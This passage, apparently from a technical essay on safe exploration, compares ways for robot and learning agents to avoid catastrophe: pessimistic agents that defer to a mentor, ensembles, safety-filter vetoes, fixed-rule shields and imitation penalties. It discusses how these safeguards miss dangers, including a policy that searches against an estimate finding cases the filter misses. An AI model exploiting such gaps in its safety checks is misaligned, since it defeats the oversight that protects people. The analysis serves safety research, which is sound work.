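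The proof has four steps. First, μ and μ_E make identical predictions until E happens, so Bayes' rule changes their weights by the same factor, and the weight of μ_E stays at c_E times that of μ. Second, by Doob's martingale inequality, the probability that the weight of the true model, μ, ever falls to 1/c of its starting value is at most 1/c. Third, if c = c_E w(μ)/(1 − β), the weight of μ_E stays above 1 − β, except with probability δ. The agent must then keep μ_E, because the other models together weigh less than β. Fourth, any policy about to cause E now has a worst case of zero, so the agent prefers a policy with a positive worst case, and if there is none, the mentor acts.

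This safety can require extreme pessimism. The product c_E w(μ) is the prior weight of the warning model. If that weight is 0.001, a δ of 1% requires a β of 0.99999. If the prior halves a model's weight for every extra bit of code, a 100-bit detector makes c_E about 10⁻³⁰, and 1 − β would have to be below 10⁻³² for the same δ. Cohen and Hutter point out that mentor-led practice can raise the true model's weight, but it would not change c_E.

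They also prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much as the mentor and that its chance of deferring approaches zero, but not how quickly. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) derives rates for a simpler agent. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent considers a reward as low as −L possible, so it has little to gain from novelty and a lot to lose. A mentor takes over when the agent's expected value drops to −1, and also at random times so that the agent can learn. With a discount factor of 0.99 and the schedule used in the proof, the mentor acts about 70% of the time around the millionth step and 26% around the billionth.

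### What a few similar networks leave out

Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that their agent is only practical with very simple models. An ensemble needs less computation, but it may not include the models predicting disaster that their proof relies on. A model in which leaping destroys the robot fits a log of slow walking as well as the true model does, so the ideal agent keeps it. Each network in an ensemble learns only one way to extrapolate from that log, and nothing ensures that any of them predicts the disaster. If all five networks predict an upright landing, the worst-case prediction is also an upright landing.

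Suppose each network independently had a 10% chance of predicting the fall. All five would miss it 59% of the time, and reducing this to 1 in 100,000 would take 110 networks. Real networks share errors, so even 110 might not be enough.

Seo and Bajcsy (2026) come closer to the ideal in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*. They search for the worst next state within a calibrated range around the model's prediction and choose the robot's action for that case. With a real robot arm, this reduced the failure rate from 44% to 13%. They exclude next states unlike the training data, because the search could otherwise produce absurd disasters and make the robot avoid almost everything. But a real catastrophe may be unlike the training data, and Cohen and Hutter's agent is safe because it does not rule out such possibilities.

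### How rarely a safeguard may miss

If a safeguard independently misses each dangerous action with probability m, the chance that it misses at least one of n dangerous actions is 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ. To keep this chance below 1% over 1,000 dangerous actions, m must be no more than about 1 in 100,000.

Confirming such a low failure rate takes many trials. After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) uses this formula to show that certifying a rate of one in a billion takes three billion runs without a failure.

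| Miss rate | Chance of a miss in 1,000 opportunities | Trials without a miss needed to confirm the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | over 99.9% | 149 |
| 0.2% | 86% | about 1,500 |
| 0.01% | 10% | about 30,000 |
| 0.001% | 1% | about 300,000 |

These have to be dangerous trials. If one step in a thousand is dangerous, 300,000 of them correspond to 300 million ordinary steps.

Published tests are far too small to establish a very low failure rate. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that 45 episodes without a failure certify a failure rate of at most 5% at 90% confidence. An agent with a 5% failure rate would almost certainly fail within 1,000 episodes. In the tomato-throwing test in *When World Models Lie*, each filter faced 20 failed throws per condition. Even if a filter had prevented all 20, the test would have shown only that its miss rate was below about 14%.

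The calculation also assumes that every trial has the same chance of failure, a simplification that *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) makes explicitly. A policy that searches against the estimate violates this assumption, so trials that engineers chose before training the policy could be much easier than the cases the policy finds.

Engineers can reduce the number of trials by proving part of the system safe and testing only the rest. If fixed rules provably handle all but 0.1% of dangerous opportunities, the learned safeguard can miss 1% of the remainder, a rate that about 300 trials can confirm. The engineers would still have to know that the remainder is only 0.1% and sample their trials from it.

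### Penalty, veto or deferral

A designer can use an uncertainty estimate to subtract a penalty, to forbid an action, or to call a person.

| Use | What it needs | If the estimate is too low for a bad action | If it is too high for a good action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | A penalty larger than the predicted advantage of every bad action | The agent takes the action if its predicted reward is high enough | The agent gives up some reward |
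| Veto | A threshold that separates bad actions from good ones, and a safe fallback | The agent is free to take the action | The agent stops or retreats |
| Deferral | The same kind of threshold, and a capable person who responds in time | The agent does not ask | The person answers an unnecessary request |

A high predicted reward can outweigh a penalty but not a veto. Suppose the uncertainty estimate for the leap is 0.6. A penalty with a weight of 10 subtracts 6, which cancels a predicted reward of 6 but leaves 594 of a predicted reward of 600. A veto with a threshold of 0.5 blocks the leap in both cases.

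Like MOReL's threshold, a veto can work even if the uncertainty estimates are uniformly too small, but only if they rank actions very accurately near the threshold. Suppose the estimates for safe and dangerous actions follow normal distributions of equal width, with the mean for dangerous actions three standard deviations higher. A random dangerous action then has a higher estimate than a random safe one 98% of the time. A threshold that misses 2% of dangerous actions blocks 17% of safe ones. Lowering it until it misses only 1 in 100,000 dangerous actions blocks 90% of safe ones.

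### What a veto costs in practice

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* describes a filter that can veto a robot's actions. A world model predicts what follows each action, and an ensemble estimates the uncertainty at each predicted step. The filter treats high uncertainty as a failure, like a collision. It learns which states still allow the robot to avoid both, and if an action would take the robot out of those states, a backup policy takes over. The uncertainty threshold comes from conformal calibration on familiar data, which limits false alarms but not missed dangers.

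The filter's accuracy depended heavily on its threshold in a simulated car whose training data contained no unsafe states. With the calibrated threshold, the filter recognized 95% of unsafe states and accepted 93% of safe ones. Raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states it recognized to 43%. Lowering it by 0.3 increased that share only to 96%, and the filter then accepted 85% of safe states.

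In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without toppling the top one. The table shows results from 1,000 random starts.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Also vetoes high predicted variance (MOPO's heuristic) | 64% | 25% | 11% | 39% |
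| Also vetoes a high spread of mean predictions | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
| Also vetoes high entropy-based disagreement | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

The entropy-based measure, which the paper recommends and which resembles Young's, halved the failures and raised the success rate, so the veto was useful. But one attempt in five still failed, which is 20,000 times the target of 1 in 100,000. Using the spread of mean predictions instead avoided slightly more failures, but left ten more attempts unfinished for each additional failure avoided. That would be worthwhile if a failure meant an injury, but not if it meant a fallen block. *When World Models Lie* similarly defends its own filter, which also left more attempts unfinished, by arguing that failures are irreversible, while a robot that has stopped can continue later.

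Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) studied the cost of false alarms directly in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*. Their filters use classifiers trained on labeled hazards rather than relying on ensemble disagreement, but the same trade-off applies. They grouped similar latent states and actions into cells and measured the *overlap*, the share of safe cases whose cell also contains a hazard. They proved that a filter making one decision per cell must refuse at least that share of safe cases to block every recorded hazard.

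In their test, a planner steered a ball through a maze with a randomly placed block that was visible only in the camera image. The overlap was 96–97% in the world model's latent space, 94–96% when they also trained the world model on safety labels, and 44–46% in a separate encoder trained only on those labels. They calibrated each of their working filters to a chosen miss rate, and these filters could make finer distinctions within cells.

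| Latent space | Safe actions refused at 2% misses | Safe actions refused at 0.2% misses | Goals reached by the planner (2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 30% | 67% | 39% |
| World model trained with safety labels | 32% | 64% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 16% | 28% | 72% |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of goals, but it hit a wall or the block in 48% of episodes. With the separate encoder's filter, the collision rate fell to 7%. A good representation can therefore prevent most of the performance loss from a veto, at least at a 2% miss rate.

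However, a filter with an acceptable average miss rate can still be dangerously unreliable for one type of hazard. The world model's latent space did not encode the block's position, and its filter missed only 1.8% of all hazards but 15% of those caused by the block.

The calibration method also could not have reached much lower miss rates, because it needs at least 1/δ − 1 recorded hazards for a miss rate of δ. Mootz and colleagues had 598, enough for about 0.17%. A rate of 1 in 100,000 would take 99,999 hazards and would presumably block even more safe actions. The guarantee covers random actions like those in the log, and the paper leaves extending it to actions a planner selects for future work.

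### Asking a person

With deferral, a robot asks for help instead of stalling. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study how many requests this takes. The agent tries to maximize the product of the probabilities of avoiding catastrophe at each step. They assume that a mentor's action in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one, with a loss of at most L times the distance between the two.

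Even with this assumption, they prove that in the worst case any agent must either keep asking at a constant rate or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of rules that an agent could learn in the ordinary setting, which has no catastrophes, the rate of requests and the extra risk compared with the mentor both approach zero over time.

The distance assumption may not help much at very low risk levels. Suppose the chance of catastrophe can rise by one percentage point per centimeter of difference between two situations. To guarantee an added risk below 1 in 100,000, an agent could reuse the mentor's advice only in situations that differ from the original by less than a hundredth of a millimeter.

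Cohen and Hutter note that a mentor may fail to recognize a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if the same mentor would never cause it. Their agent therefore asks the mentor to act rather than approve its plan. For example, a driver who knows one safe maneuver can take the wheel, even if they couldn't recognize every unsafe maneuver the agent might propose.

Capable mentors can be expensive or unavailable, so *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) proposes an agent that does nothing on very unfamiliar inputs. This works only if doing nothing is safe, as it may be for a robot standing still but not for one in mid-stride.

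### Short horizons and fixed rules

An agent that can always stop may not need uncertainty estimates with an accurate scale. It can rank a few short plans, carry out the start of the best one, and check again. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, August 2026) presents such a system, in which a world model ranks up to 16 plans lasting two seconds or less. If no plan is acceptable, the robot stops, backs up, looks for new plans and finally calls a person.

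Their results partly support relying on how predicted risks rank plans. Training without a term that rewards calibration more than tripled the calibration error of the predicted collision risks, from 0.04 to 0.14, but barely changed how well they ranked plans and reduced task success by only two percentage points.

But in Zhong and colleagues' design, every safety guarantee comes from a *shield*, a set of fixed rules with no learned parts. The rules check collisions, joint limits, balance and forbidden areas, and whether the robot could still brake after carrying out the next part of the plan. The robot uses the ranking only to choose among plans that the shield permits. Zhong and colleagues argue that a large penalty on collisions would not be equivalent to the shield, because a sufficiently wrong model could still rank a dangerous plan first.

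They ran 600 simulated episodes for each version of the system.

| System | Task success | Episodes with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 54% | 18% |
| Ranking only | 59% | 9% |
| Shield only | 55% | 4% |
| Ranking and shield | 62% | 3% |
| Random choice and shield | 31% | 7% |

The shield prevented more collisions than the ranking did, and the difference between 3% and 4% is within sampling error. But the shield did not block every collision, or the rate would have been zero even with random plans. Zhong and colleagues warn that the shield's guarantee does not cover hazards missing from its model of the robot and surroundings, such as a transparent obstacle, a heavy load that lengthens the stopping distance, or a person who steps in after the check.

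Fixed rules are therefore the best protection against dangers that engineers can specify and sensors can detect. Cohen and Hutter designed their agent for the remaining dangers, since engineers who could define every bad outcome could program an agent to avoid them.

### Staying near known behavior

Designers can also keep the agent close to observed human behavior, which protects against dangers that nobody has specified, provided the people observed avoided them. Designers often do this by training a network to imitate people and penalizing the agent for departing from the network's predictions. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) argues that an ordinary imitator is too weak a standard, because the agent avoids only actions that the imitator confidently predicts a person would never take.

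Suppose a person would choose the leap with a probability of one in a billion, but the imitator has no similar situation in its training data and gives the leap a probability of 5%. The usual penalty, based on the logarithm of the probability, for always leaping is about 21 units when measured against the person but only 3 when measured against the imitator. The penalty is therefore weakest in the situations least covered by the imitator's training data. The paper's remedy is a pessimistic imitator that requests help when it is uncertain, so that the agent avoids anything a person *might* never do.

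Cohen and Hutter's agent has a similar property. As β approaches 1, the probability that it ever takes an action its mentor would never take approaches zero, provided a program can identify such actions within the assumed limits. The agent can still outperform its mentor. If the mentor flips a coin to choose between two actions and one earns twice as much, the agent learns to choose that one more often. But it could not learn an action its mentor would never attempt, so a designer who wants new skills would have to accept more risk or find a mentor who can demonstrate them.

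Nor does familiar behavior protect a robot once the floor turns to ice.
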